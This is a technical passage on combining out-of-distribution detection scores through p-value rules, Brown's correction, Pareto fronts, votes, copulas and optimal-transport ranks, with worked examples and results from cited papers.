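The Bonferroni and Simes formulas give a combined p-value directly. For the other rules, we get the p-value by comparing the combined score with its distribution on ID data. If the scores are independent, this distribution is chi-squared with $2K$ degrees of freedom for Fisher's rule, standard normal for Stouffer's and standard Cauchy for the Cauchy combination. For two independent scores whose p-values multiply to $q$, Fisher's combined p-value is $q(1-\ln q)$.

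Consider one input with p-values (0.001, 0.9) and another with (0.03, 0.03). The first is very unusual on one score and ordinary on the other, while the second is fairly unusual on both. Their combined p-values are:

| Rule | (0.001, 0.9) | (0.03, 0.03) | More anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | Tie |
| Stouffer | 0.10 | 0.0039 | Second |
| Bonferroni | 0.002 | 0.06 | First |
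| Simes | 0.002 | 0.03 | First |
| Cauchy | 0.002 | 0.03 | First |

Fisher's rule depends only on the product of the p-values, which is 0.0009 for both inputs, so they tie. The tie may be due to the size of the calibration set. If the first input's p-value of 0.001 is the lowest that 999 calibration inputs allow, a larger set might lower it to 0.00001, and the first input would then rank well above the second.

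Stouffer's rule treats high and low p-values symmetrically, so a p-value of 0.9 cancels much of the evidence from a p-value of 0.001. Bonferroni's rule uses only the lowest p-value. The Cauchy rule behaves similarly because it sums $\tan((\frac12-p)\pi)$, which is roughly $1/(\pi p)$ for small $p$, so the lowest p-value dominates.

The Cauchy rule also works poorly when a p-value is close to 1. With p-values of 0.001 and 0.999, its two terms cancel and the combined p-value is 0.5. Stouffer's rule also gives 0.5, whereas Fisher's gives 0.008. A conformal p-value equals 1 when the new input scores below every calibration input. The Cauchy and Stouffer formulas then give minus infinity, and the input ranks as ordinary whatever its other scores are. Users of either rule therefore have to cap p-values slightly below 1.

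### Why no rule is best

Allan Birnbaum proved in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance* (1954) that every rule for combining p-values is the best possible against some alternative, provided that lowering a p-value never makes the combined result less significant. Theory alone therefore can't determine which of these rules to use. For a detector, the alternative is the distribution of the OOD data.

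Some rules give the best ordering for a known distribution of OOD p-values. The z-value of a score, $z_j = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_j)$, has a standard normal distribution on ID data, whatever the distribution of the original score. Stouffer's rule is best if the scores are independent and OOD inputs raise every z-value by the same amount on average, without changing its spread. Fisher's rule is best if the p-values of OOD inputs are independent with density $a\,p^{a-1}$, with the same $a$ between 0 and 1 for every score. The minimum p-value, like the maximum of standardized scores, suits OOD inputs that strongly affect a single score.

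Reehorst and Schniter (2025) explain in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* that, when scores are independent, the best weight for each score is the average shift of its z-value on OOD inputs. With several scores, the ordering of inputs depends on the ratios between these shifts, so no single test is the most powerful against all possible shifts.

Their solution is to estimate the shifts separately for each input. They take the shifts that make the observed z-values most likely, on the condition that each is at least 0.25. This is a generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT), and its fused score is a sum with one term per score:

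$$\begin{cases} z_j^2/2 & \text{if } z_j > 0.25 \\ 0.25\,z_j - 0.03125 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

High z-values contribute in proportion to their squares, while low ones reduce the total only slightly. The result is 4.42 for the p-values (0.001, 0.9) and 3.54 for (0.03, 0.03), so the first input ranks as more anomalous.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh et al., 2022) argues against summing scores. Its example uses two independent scores that are standard normal on ID data and whose means shift to 1 and −1 on OOD data. Their sum has the same distribution on ID and OOD data, so a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs also flags only 5% of OOD inputs. Testing the scores separately, and flagging an input if its lower p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05, catches 17% of OOD inputs.

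The example depends on a score that is lower on OOD inputs, as reconstruction error was on the photographs of house numbers. If both means are 1 instead, the sum catches 41% of OOD inputs and the separate tests catch 32%. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is better in this case, but they object that nobody knows beforehand which case will arise. That is a reason to avoid relying on a sum, but it isn't evidence that sums usually do worse.

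### Correlated scores

Scores from the same network are rarely independent, and Fisher's rule then overstates the evidence. In the extreme case, suppose someone enters the same score twice. An input with a p-value of 0.05 has a product of 0.0025, and Fisher's combined p-value is

$$0.0025 \times (1 - \ln 0.0025) = 0.0175$$

although the second copy adds no information. A detector that flags combined p-values below 0.05 would flag 9.3% of ID inputs. Stouffer's rule is affected more, giving 0.010. Bonferroni's gives 0.10, which is too cautious, and Simes's and Cauchy's both give the correct 0.05.

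When only one score is used, this error affects the threshold but not the order, because a lower p-value still gives a lower combined p-value. When a different score is also included, entering the first one twice can change the order. Suppose one input has p-values of 0.02 on score A and 0.2 on score B, and another has 0.2 on A and 0.01 on B. Fisher's rule ranks inputs by the product of their p-values, here 0.004 and 0.002, so the second input is ranked as more anomalous. If A is entered twice, the products become 0.00008 and 0.0004, and the first input is ranked as more anomalous. Several nearly identical scores therefore act like one score with a large weight.

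Dadalto and colleagues correct Fisher's rule with a method that Brown proposed in 1975. If $S$ is Fisher's statistic, they estimate its mean and variance on ID data and replace the usual chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one:

$$S \sim c\,\chi^2_{k'}, \qquad c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[S]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[S]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

For the duplicated score, $S = -4\ln p$ has mean 4 and variance 16, so $c = 2$ and $k' = 2$, and the combined p-value is exactly 0.05 again. In general the correction is approximate, because the statistic for partly correlated scores may not follow a rescaled chi-squared distribution.

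Brown's correction changes the distribution that $S$ is compared against but leaves $S$ itself unchanged, so the inputs stay in the same order. Dadalto and colleagues note this and report a single AUROC for both versions. Improving the order would require changing the weights, and ID data alone can't determine the best ones.

### How the rules compare on images

Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 existing scores from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested them on eight OOD datasets. The scores included one minus MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbour distance. Fisher's rule had the highest average AUROC, 0.898. The best single score, a cosine similarity called MaxCos, averaged 0.884, and the worst, the Mahalanobis score, averaged 0.696.

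The main benefit was consistency. Fisher's rule beat all 14 scores on four of the eight datasets and came within 0.027 AUROC of the best score on the other four. No single score was as consistent. For example, MaxCos was the best score on Textures, with an AUROC of 0.984, but it reached only 0.696 on a set of ImageNet-like classes, where the best score reached 0.782.

The conversion to p-values may not have caused the improvement. A plain average of the 14 p-values had an AUROC of 0.893, the same as a plain average of the 14 z-scores from the previous section. Min–max scaling gave 0.891. Most of Fisher's small advantage therefore comes from how it combines the p-values, since logarithms give more weight to the lowest ones. The conversion mattered more for rules that use only the most uncertain of the 14 scores. Their AUROC was 0.885 with p-values, 0.879 with min–max scaling and 0.874 with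 z-scores.

The choice of scores mattered more than the choice of rule. Dadalto and colleagues tried every subset, and the best combination of four scores averaged 0.914. One of the four, based on gradients, was the second-worst score on its own, so dropping weak scores isn't a reliable way to find a good subset. Finding these four required OOD data, and the best subset for easy OOD images differed from the best one for hard images.

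Reehorst and Schniter compared the rules on networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to other images. They computed six kinds of score on each image at four rotations, which makes 24 scores. In one test, CIFAR-10 was the ID data and four other datasets were OOD. In a harder test, nine CIFAR-10 classes were ID and the tenth was OOD, with each class taking its turn. The average AUROCs from the two papers were:

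| Rule | ImageNet, 14 scores | CIFAR-10 against other datasets, 24 scores | One CIFAR-10 class held out, 24 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.898 | 0.967 | 0.815 |
| Stouffer | 0.896 | 0.967 | 0.818 |
| Simes | 0.892 | 0.956 | 0.817 |
| Minimum | 0.885 | 0.955 | 0.816 |
| GLRT | Not tested | 0.968 | 0.824 |

Fisher's rule was the best of the four classical rules on ImageNet and the worst when one class was held out, though the differences in the held-out test were tiny. The rules differed more on individual classes, as Birnbaum's result would suggest. The minimum scored 0.641 and Stouffer's rule 0.585 when cars were OOD, but Stouffer's rule led by 0.851 to 0.799 when dogs were OOD. The GLRT had the highest average in both tests, but its lead over Fisher's rule on ImageNet was less than 0.001.

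Adding scores sometimes made detection worse. With one class held out, the GLRT had an average AUROC of 0.845 when it combined only the four scores based on the top class probability, one for each rotation, and 0.824 when it combined all 24. For held-out deer, the AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.851. The other kinds of score were much weaker in this test, and a rule that treats all p-values alike can't give them less weight.

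### A case with nearly independent scores

Fisher's rule is most likely to help when the scores carry separate information. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues looked for two such scores for generative models, which learn the distribution of images instead of labels, in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022). Low likelihood under the model is a natural score, but it can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so the score's AUROC was between 0.06 and 0.16.

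They combined two other statistics. The typicality statistic measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the training average, in either direction. The score statistic uses the gradient of the log-likelihood to measure how strongly the image would change the model's parameters. The two can differ, for example, on a standard normal distribution in many dimensions. Almost all its samples lie far from the centre, so a point exactly at the centre is anomalous. The score statistic doesn't detect this point because the gradient there is zero. The typicality statistic does, because the point's likelihood is far above average.

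On a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the correlation between the two statistics was only −0.014, and Fisher's statistic closely followed the chi-squared distribution for independent scores. The AUROCs for some of the models were:

| Model | ID data | OOD data | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, with dropout | Clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
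| Glow, RMSProp optimizer | Clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| PixelCNN++, second model | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| Glow, Adam optimizer | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |

Combining the two statistics usually helped when both worked. In the second row, typicality was worse than chance, and Fisher's rule did worse than the score statistic alone. The harmonic mean of the two p-values, which orders small p-values almost the same way as the Cauchy rule, reached 0.885 in that row because it depends less on the larger p-value. In the first row, the harmonic mean reached 0.915, which was worse than Fisher's rule.

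No combination did well at detecting CIFAR-100 images as OOD for models trained on CIFAR-10. Fisher's rule had AUROCs below 0.6 in every case, so combining independent scores helps little when neither score can distinguish the two datasets.

### Controlling false alarms

P-values also promise a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, which is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. Magesh and colleagues designed a test that keeps this rate under a target $\alpha$ however the scores depend on each other. It adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. The detector flags an input if, for at least one $i$ from 1 to $K$,

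$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\alpha}{K\,C}, \qquad C = (1+\epsilon)\Big(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\Big)$$

Without $C$, this would be Simes's rule with a threshold of $\alpha$. The sum of fractions in $C$ allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for an unlucky calibration set. Both only lower the threshold, so the test orders inputs as Simes's rule does.

The protection requires a large calibration set. With 11 scores, $\epsilon = 1$ and a target of 5%, the lowest p-value must be below about 0.00075 to trigger an alarm by itself. A p-value that low is impossible with 999 calibration inputs, however extreme the score. It becomes possible with about 1,330 inputs, but the guarantee requires more inputs than that.

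Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images and combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers, energy, and a Gram score for each layer, which measures how far the correlations between features stray from their range in the training data. These are the shares of OOD images that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis, one layer | Gram, sum over layers | Energy | Mahalanobis layers and energy, combined | All nine scores, combined |
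|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.0% | 90.0% | 42.4% | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 82.8% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 84.1% | 81.8% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 83.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The energy score missed most of the house-number images but did well elsewhere, and combining it with the other scores fixed this. Adding the Gram scores helped slightly on house numbers and hurt slightly on the other three datasets. Some of the gain over a single Mahalanobis score came from using more layers. In a ResNet-34, combining five layers raised detection of ImageNet images from 85.5% to 96.9%, and adding the other six scores raised it only to 97.0%.

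They also compare their test with "naive averaging", which is in fact a majority vote that flags an input when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. With the ResNet-34, this baseline detected between 81% and 91% of OOD images, while their test detected at least 97%. Because the baseline doesn't sum the scores, the comparison doesn't support their argument against sums.

The guarantee assumes that new ID inputs are exchangeable with the calibration images, which came from the ID training set. If the networks had been trained on those images, new ID images could look less typical than the calibration images and trigger more false alarms than the theorem allows. But the measured false-alarm rates stayed under the theoretical limit in all four combinations of network and ID dataset tested.

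### A threshold for any fused score

A simpler method avoids the problem of dependence altogether. Reehorst and Schniter compute the fused score first and then convert that one number to a p-value. If $t(x)$ is the fused score, they take $v$ fresh ID inputs and compute

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of fresh inputs with a fused score of at least } t(x)}{v+1}$$

The argument about ranks applies to $t$ as it did to a single score. Flagging inputs with $\hat q(x) \le 0.05$ therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on average, however correlated the scores are and however $t$ combines them. The same method sets a valid threshold for Fisher's rule without Brown's correction, a sum of z-scores, SIRC, or a rank from optimal transport. Since all of these can have the same guarantee, the choice between them should depend on the order each produces.

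The fused score must be fixed before the fresh inputs are used. If someone tries 20 sets of weights and keeps the one that flags the fewest fresh inputs, those inputs no longer behave like new ones, and the true false-alarm rate will tend to be higher than the rate measured on them. The maps from scores to p-values are part of the fused score, so they need their own calibration data. Reehorst and Schniter fit theirs on the training set, which may make the individual p-values inaccurate but doesn't affect the final threshold.

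The 5% is also an average over all the sets of fresh inputs that one might have drawn, while a deployed system has only one. With 999 fresh inputs, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5%, and about one set in ten gives a rate above 5.9%. Reehorst and Schniter lower the threshold to allow for this. To be 90% sure that the true rate is at most 5%, the system should flag only inputs with $\hat q(x) \le 0.041$. (The detection rates in their experiments use thresholds set on the test data, so they don't include the cost of this caution.)

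None of these guarantees covers the detection rate. A random number used as the fused score would satisfy the same guarantee, flagging 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. Magesh and colleagues point out that guaranteeing more requires information about the possible OOD data.

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of ID inputs, about 85% of its alarms are false. Bergamin and colleagues address this by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across a batch of inputs to limit the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged. The limit held for their models of clothing images, but for their CIFAR-10 models it held only at less strict targets.

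Selective prediction also needs a different definition of a false alarm, because these methods count every flagged ID input as a mistake, even when the classifier gets it wrong and the system should withhold the prediction. If the calibration inputs have labels, one can compute $\hat q$ from only the correctly classified ones. The guarantee then limits the share of correct predictions that the system withholds.

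## Dominance, votes and joint distribution functions

Fisher's, Stouffer's and the other rules for p-values differ in how far they let a low score offset a high one, but none of them ranks an input as less uncertain than one it dominates. One input dominates another if it is at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. Dominance requires no weights, common scale or guess about the OOD data, but it leaves many pairs undecided.

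### How many pairs dominance decides

Suppose a detector has $m$ independent scores without ties, and we draw two ID inputs at random. The first input is higher on each score with probability 1/2, so it is higher on all of them with probability $2^{-m}$. The same holds for the second input, so dominance decides the pair with probability

$$2 \cdot 2^{-m} = 2^{1-m}$$

This probability is 1/2 for two scores, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) give the same result for optimization problems with several goals in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, and note that positive correlation raises the probability and negative correlation lowers it. For two normally distributed scores, the probability is 2/3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1/3 at −0.5.

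AUROC is computed over pairs of one ID and one OOD input, and dominance decides more of these pairs when the scores tend to be higher on OOD inputs. Suppose two independent scores are standard normal on ID data, and on OOD data the mean of each is higher by 1. The OOD input then dominates in 58% of pairs and the ID input in 6%. Any ordering that respects dominance has an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.94, depending on how it orders the other 36%. The sum of the scores is the best ordering here and has an AUROC of 0.84.

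### Barnett's classification

The statistician Vic Barnett, in *The Ordering of Multivariate Data* (1976), sorted the ways of ordering vectors into four kinds:

- Marginal ordering ranks the inputs on each score separately.
- Reduced ordering turns each vector into one number and ranks inputs by that number, as every fused score does.
- Partial ordering sorts inputs into groups and ranks the groups, but not the inputs within them.
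- Conditional ordering uses one score first and another afterwards, for example by grouping inputs by Mahalanobis score and ranking each group by MSP.

Converting scores to p-values gives a marginal ordering. *Center-Outward Distribution Functions, Quantiles, Ranks, and Signs in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2018) points out that ranking each component separately avoids the problem of ordering vectors. This is why p-values still need a combining rule such as Fisher's. Dominance leads most directly to a partial ordering.

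### Pareto fronts

To build that ordering, we can start with the inputs that dominate no other input. These form the first Pareto front, the most trustworthy group. We then remove them, find the inputs that dominate none of the rest, and repeat until no inputs remain. We could also start at the uncertain end, with the inputs that no other input dominates. The two procedures can disagree badly, as in this invented example:

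| Input | Percentile on first score | Percentile on second score | Front, from the trustworthy end | Front, from the uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| H | 30 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| J | 40 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| K | 60 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 5 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 80 | 85 | 3 | 1 |

Input L has the lowest first score, so it can't dominate anything, and the highest second score, so nothing can dominate it. It therefore ranks among the most trustworthy inputs or the most uncertain ones, depending on which end of the ordering we start from.

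Fronts also become coarser as the number of scores grows. An input's front number is the length of the longest chain of inputs that ends with it, where each input dominates the one before. *A Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the continuum limit of non-dominated sorting* (2013) uses this equivalence to study the shape of the fronts. With two independent scores, $n$ inputs form about $2\sqrt n$ fronts, so a million inputs form about 2,000. A simulation in *A PDE-based approach to non-dominated sorting* (2013) produced 1,938. With $m$ scores, the number of fronts grows only like $n^{1/m}$. A calibration set of 1,000 inputs gives about 60 fronts with two independent scores but no more than about 15 with four.

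The first front meanwhile absorbs more and more of the inputs. For independent scores, its expected size is

$$\frac{n}{(m-1)!}\int_0^1 (1-x)^{n-1}(-\ln x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

For 1,000 inputs, this gives:

| Independent scores | Chance that dominance decides a pair | Expected inputs on the first front |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 29 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 765 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 999 |

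Ilienko and Jin (2026) show in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that once the number of independent scores is well above $2\log_2 n$, which is about 20 for 1,000 inputs, the chance that any input dominates another approaches zero, so fronts no longer rank the inputs. Allmendinger and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated optimization problems with 1,024 candidate solutions. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were on the first front with two goals, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

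Uncertainty scores from one network are often positively correlated, so their fronts should remain more useful for ranking than these figures suggest. But we also have less reason to combine scores that are strongly correlated.

### Pareto depth as an anomaly score

Fronts can still work well with few scores. *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (Hsiao, Xu and colleagues, 2015) applies them to pairs of examples instead of single inputs. The method measures the dissimilarity of each pair of training examples on several criteria and sorts the resulting vectors into fronts, starting with the most similar pairs. It then pairs a new input with its nearest neighbours on each criterion. Each new pair's depth is the position of the first front that contains a training pair at least as dissimilar as the new pair on every criterion. The new input's anomaly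 score is the average depth of its pairs.

This way of placing new pairs avoids the problem with input L. If a new pair is more dissimilar than every training pair on even one criterion, no front contains a suitable training pair, so the new pair is placed beyond every front.

Hsiao and colleagues compared Pareto depth with five standard detectors applied to weighted sums of the criteria. In a simulation with six criteria, where each anomaly differed from normal data in one group of attributes, Pareto depth had an AUROC of 0.885. No standard detector exceeded 0.873 with the best of 600 sets of weights, or 0.757 with the median set. On pedestrians' paths, with walking speed and path shape as the criteria, Pareto depth scored 0.944. One standard detector reached 0.952 with its best weights but only 0.754 with its median ones, and finding the best weights would require labelled anomalies.

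Hsiao and colleagues prove that, on average and for large samples, weighted sums miss at least a sixth of the first front with two criteria, and up to a quarter as criteria are added. For example, none of the vectors (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) dominates another, so all three are on the first front. But no weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks (6, 6) lowest, because one of the other two always has a smaller sum. Hsiao and colleagues call their approach "provably better" than linear combinations, but their theorem doesn't show that missing such vectors makes detection worse. When score vectors are normally distributed with the same covariance on ID and OOD data, a weighted sum is the best possible ordering, even though it misses part of the front.

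### The monotonicity requirement

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) use dominance to constrain other rules. Their detectors flag an input if its score vector falls in a certain region, and raising one score while the others stay fixed must never move an input out of that region. They consider this requirement natural because each score is already an OOD score.

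The best weight on a score can be negative, as in the earlier example of two strongly correlated scores, so the best ordering isn't always monotone. But without OOD examples, nobody can tell whether a negative weight would help or hurt, so requiring monotonicity seems a sensible default. TriScore, whose weights change with the input, violates this requirement.

### Majority votes

The simplest method that Novello and colleagues propose gives each score $s_j$ its own threshold $\tau_j$ and flags an input when

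$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf 1(s_j \ge \tau_j) \ge \frac m2$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the votes tie, the detector flags the input. To get an ordering instead of a single decision, the method sets all thresholds so that each score alone would flag the same share of ID inputs, then varies that share.

This amounts to ranking inputs by one of their percentiles. With three scores, a majority vote requires at least two to exceed their thresholds, so the fused score is the middle percentile. An input at percentiles (99.9, 50, 40) then ties with one at (50, 50, 40), however extreme its first score is.

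Novello and colleagues also tried three other votes:

| Vote | Flags an input when | Percentile that sets the order, with four scores |
|---|---|---|
| ANY | At least one score is above its threshold | Highest |
| LOOSE (the majority vote above) | At least half are | Second highest |
| STRICT | More than half are | Third highest |
| ALL | Every score is | Lowest |

They found LOOSE and STRICT the most effective, with a slight preference for LOOSE. With only two scores, LOOSE is the same as ANY and STRICT is the same as ALL, so a "majority vote" between two detectors can mean either that one alarm is enough or that both must agree.

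### Joint distribution functions

Votes discard how far each score is from its threshold. Two other methods from Novello and colleagues use the joint distribution function, which gives the probability that an ID input is at or below given values on every score at once. The empirical version estimates it from $n$ calibration inputs:

$$\hat F(s) = \frac{\text{number of calibration inputs with every score at most } s_j}{n}$$

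Apart from ties, this is the share of calibration inputs that the new input dominates. The detector flags inputs with a high share.

The share becomes hard to estimate as the number of scores grows, for the same reason that fronts do. An input at the median of ten independent scores dominates about one in 1,024 ID inputs, so a calibration set of 1,000 contains about one input that it dominates.

The copula version replaces counting with a fitted formula. It first models each score's own distribution function $F_j$, then joins these with a copula $C$, a function that describes how the scores depend on each other:

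$$F(s) = C\big(F_1(s_1), \dots, F_m(s_m)\big)$$

For pairs of scores, Novello and colleagues chose the Frank copula:

$$C(u,v) = -\frac1\theta \ln\left(1 + \frac{(e^{-\theta u}-1)(e^{-\theta v}-1)}{e^{-\theta}-1}\right)$$

A positive $\theta$ means that the two scores tend to rise together. For larger sets, they were surprised to find that the independent copula, which multiplies the $F_j$, worked better than the normal copula, the only other one they tried that handles more than two scores.

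They also found that uniform distributions worked better for the individual scores than normal or beta distributions. A uniform distribution fitted by maximum likelihood runs from the lowest to the highest score in the data. With the independent copula, the method therefore multiplies min–max scaled scores, each capped at 0 and 1. A score just above the highest one in the fitting data and a score far beyond it are both set to 1.

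### One high score and one low score

An input at the 99.9th percentile on one score and the 10th on another can only dominate ID inputs at or below the 10th percentile on the second score, so the joint distribution function at that input is at most 0.10. In general, the function can't exceed the lowest of the individual percentiles, and for two percentiles $u$ and $v$ it can't fall below $u+v-1$. The value here is therefore between 0.099 and 0.100, whichever copula is used to model the dependence between the scores.

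If the scores are independent, the threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs is about 0.70, so this input falls well below it and isn't flagged. It ranks as more uncertain than only 33% of ID inputs. An input at the median of both scores gets 0.25 and so ranks as more uncertain than this one, although neither of its scores is unusual.

The joint upper-tail probability counts in the other direction:

$$\hat G(s) = \frac{\text{number of calibration inputs with every score at least } s_j}{n}$$

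The upper-tail probability is the share of calibration inputs that dominate the new one, and a low share means more uncertainty. *Stochastic ordering in multivariate extremes* (2022) uses the terms lower orthant and upper orthant for the regions that define the joint distribution function and the upper-tail probability. The upper-tail probability can't exceed the lowest p-value, so it is at most 0.001 for this input, and a detector based on it raises an alarm.

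The two functions differ in how they count the inputs that dominance can't compare with ours. With independent scores, our input dominates about 10% of ID inputs, about 0.09% dominate it, and the other 90% are incomparable. The joint distribution function counts the incomparable inputs as more uncertain than ours, while the upper-tail probability counts them as less uncertain.

Belloni and Winkler (2011), in *On multivariate quantiles under partial orders*, propose leaving them out. Their partial quantile index is the share of comparable inputs that the new input dominates:

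$$\tau(s) = \frac{F(s)}{F(s)+G(s)}$$

They prove that the index respects dominance. For our input, it is 0.0999/(0.0999 + 0.0009) = 0.99. Its weakness is that few inputs may be comparable. At percentiles of 99.9 and 0.1, only about two in 1,000 ID inputs are comparable, and the index is 0.5, which is uninformative.

When scores are independent, the upper-tail probability is the product of the p-values, so it gives the same order as Fisher's rule. The two orders differ when scores are correlated. Entering a score twice changes Fisher's order but not the upper-tail probability, because the second copy only repeats the condition set by the first. The joint distribution function is also unaffected by a repeated score, but Novello and colleagues lose this advantage when they multiply the $F_j$.

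The empirical upper-tail probability is zero for every input that no calibration input dominates, so all these inputs tie as the most uncertain. With four independent scores and 1,000 calibration inputs, about 7.6% of new ID inputs are in this group, so flagging exactly 5% of ID inputs would require choosing at random among the tied ones. A fitted copula would break the ties, but its values would depend on how well it fits the region where data are scarcest.

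### Agreement or a single alarm

The rules run from those that require every score to be high to those that act on one. The table compares the input at percentiles (99.9, 10) with another at (90, 90), assuming independent scores. Each entry is the share of ID inputs that rank as less uncertain:

| Rule | (99.9, 10) | (90, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| ALL vote | 19% | 99% |
| Joint distribution function | 33% | 98% |
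| Partial quantile index | 97% | 96% |
| Joint upper-tail probability | 99.3% | 94% |
| ANY vote | 99.8% | 81% |

If the detector flags 5% of ID inputs, the first two rules flag only the second input and the last two flag only the first. The partial quantile index flags both, each by a small margin.

The detection rates show what is at stake. Suppose again that two independent scores are standard normal on ID data, and that each detector flags 5% of ID inputs. These are the shares of OOD inputs it catches:

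| Rule | OOD inputs raise both means by 1 | OOD inputs raise one mean by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ALL vote | 35% | 20% |
| ANY vote | 31% | 53% |
| Sum | 41% | 41% |

Requiring both scores to agree helps little when both respond to OOD inputs, and it misses many of those inputs when only one score responds. In the extreme case, one score separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly and the other is random noise. The ANY vote catches every OOD input, the joint distribution function catches about 30%, and the ALL vote catches only 22% because an OOD input must also score high on the noise by chance.

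The point (4, −2) in the two-Gaussian plane is an example. Its Mahalanobis score is far above normal, but fewer than one ID point in a million has such a low value of one minus MSP. The joint distribution function is therefore almost zero, and the point ranks as more trustworthy than practically all the training data. The ALL vote has the same flaw. Scores are usually combined because each detects failures the others miss, and these rules are poorly suited to that purpose. Novello and colleagues report benchmark gains with the joint distribution function, but they chose which scores to combine by testing them on OOD data.

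Requiring the scores to agree is better when every score should respond to the failures that matter and false alarms do serious harm. It also helps when a harmless change can raise only one score. If a new camera shifts the features of every photograph without affecting the classifier's accuracy, a rule that flags an input when any one score is high may flag most of the photographs.

Rules that flag an input on a single alarm also become less sensitive as we add scores. With ten independent scores, each flagging 5% of ID inputs, the ANY vote flags 40% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each score can flag only about 0.5%, so every uninformative score forces a stricter threshold on the useful ones.

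## Ranking score vectors by optimal transport

The joint distribution function and the upper-tail probability both count calibration inputs in one corner of score space, so both require a way to handle inputs that can't be compared by dominance. Optimal transport ranks score vectors without comparing them with each other. It pairs each calibration vector with a point from a simple reference distribution whose points are already ordered, and gives the vector that point's rank.

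### Sorting as transport

With one score, this is just sorting. Suppose four calibration inputs have scores of 3, 50, 7 and 12, and the reference points are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The cost of a pairing is the sum of the squared distances between partners. Take any two scores $s < s'$ and two reference points $t < t'$. Pairing $s$ with $t$ and $s'$ with $t'$ costs less than the crossed pairing by

$$2\,(s'-s)(t'-t)$$

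which is always positive. The cheapest pairing therefore puts both lists in the same order, so 3 goes to 1/4, 7 to 1/2, 12 to 3/4 and 50 to 1.

Each score's rank is then the share of calibration scores at or below it. The same holds for a continuous distribution. *A note on the Regularity of Center-Outward Distribution and Quantile Functions* (2019) states that the distribution function $F$ solves Monge's transport problem of turning one distribution into another with the lowest average squared distance moved. For a single score, ranking by transport therefore gives the same order as p-values and the score itself.

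### From numbers to vectors

For score vectors $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and reference vectors $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the cheapest pairing $\sigma$ minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert s_i - t_{\sigma(i)} \rVert^2$$

Sorting cannot solve this problem. Solving it exactly takes time that grows like $n^3$, compared with $n \log n$ for sorting (Thurin, Nadjahi and Boyer, 2025, *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction*).

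For continuous distributions, the solution is a map $T$ that turns the ID distribution of score vectors into the reference distribution. A theorem by Brenier and McCann shows that $T$ is the gradient of a convex function and is essentially unique. In one dimension, the derivative of a convex function is an increasing function, so this generalizes sorting. In higher dimensions, it means that

$$\big(T(s) - T(s')\big)\cdot(s - s') \ge 0$$

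If a score vector moves in some direction, its image under the transport map can move sideways relative to that direction but never backwards. A sideways move can still lower the image's rank.

Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues (2017) introduced this way of ranking vectors in *Monge–Kantorovich Depth, Quantiles, Ranks and Signs*. They use a reference distribution on the unit ball, with the radius drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the direction uniformly from all directions. The Monge–Kantorovich rank of a vector is the distance of its image from the origin, $\lVert T(s) \rVert$. Half of all ID vectors have ranks below 0.5, and 95% below 0.95. The direction of the image, which they call the sign, indicates where the vector lies relative to the centre.

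This ordering runs from the centre of the data outwards. If the vectors are spread equally in all directions around a centre, it ranks them by distance from that centre. For other shapes, the ordering adapts to the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues show a banana-shaped cloud of points where the contours of equal rank follow the bend. Tukey's halfspace depth, an older method, can produce only convex contours and places its deepest point near the edge of the cloud.

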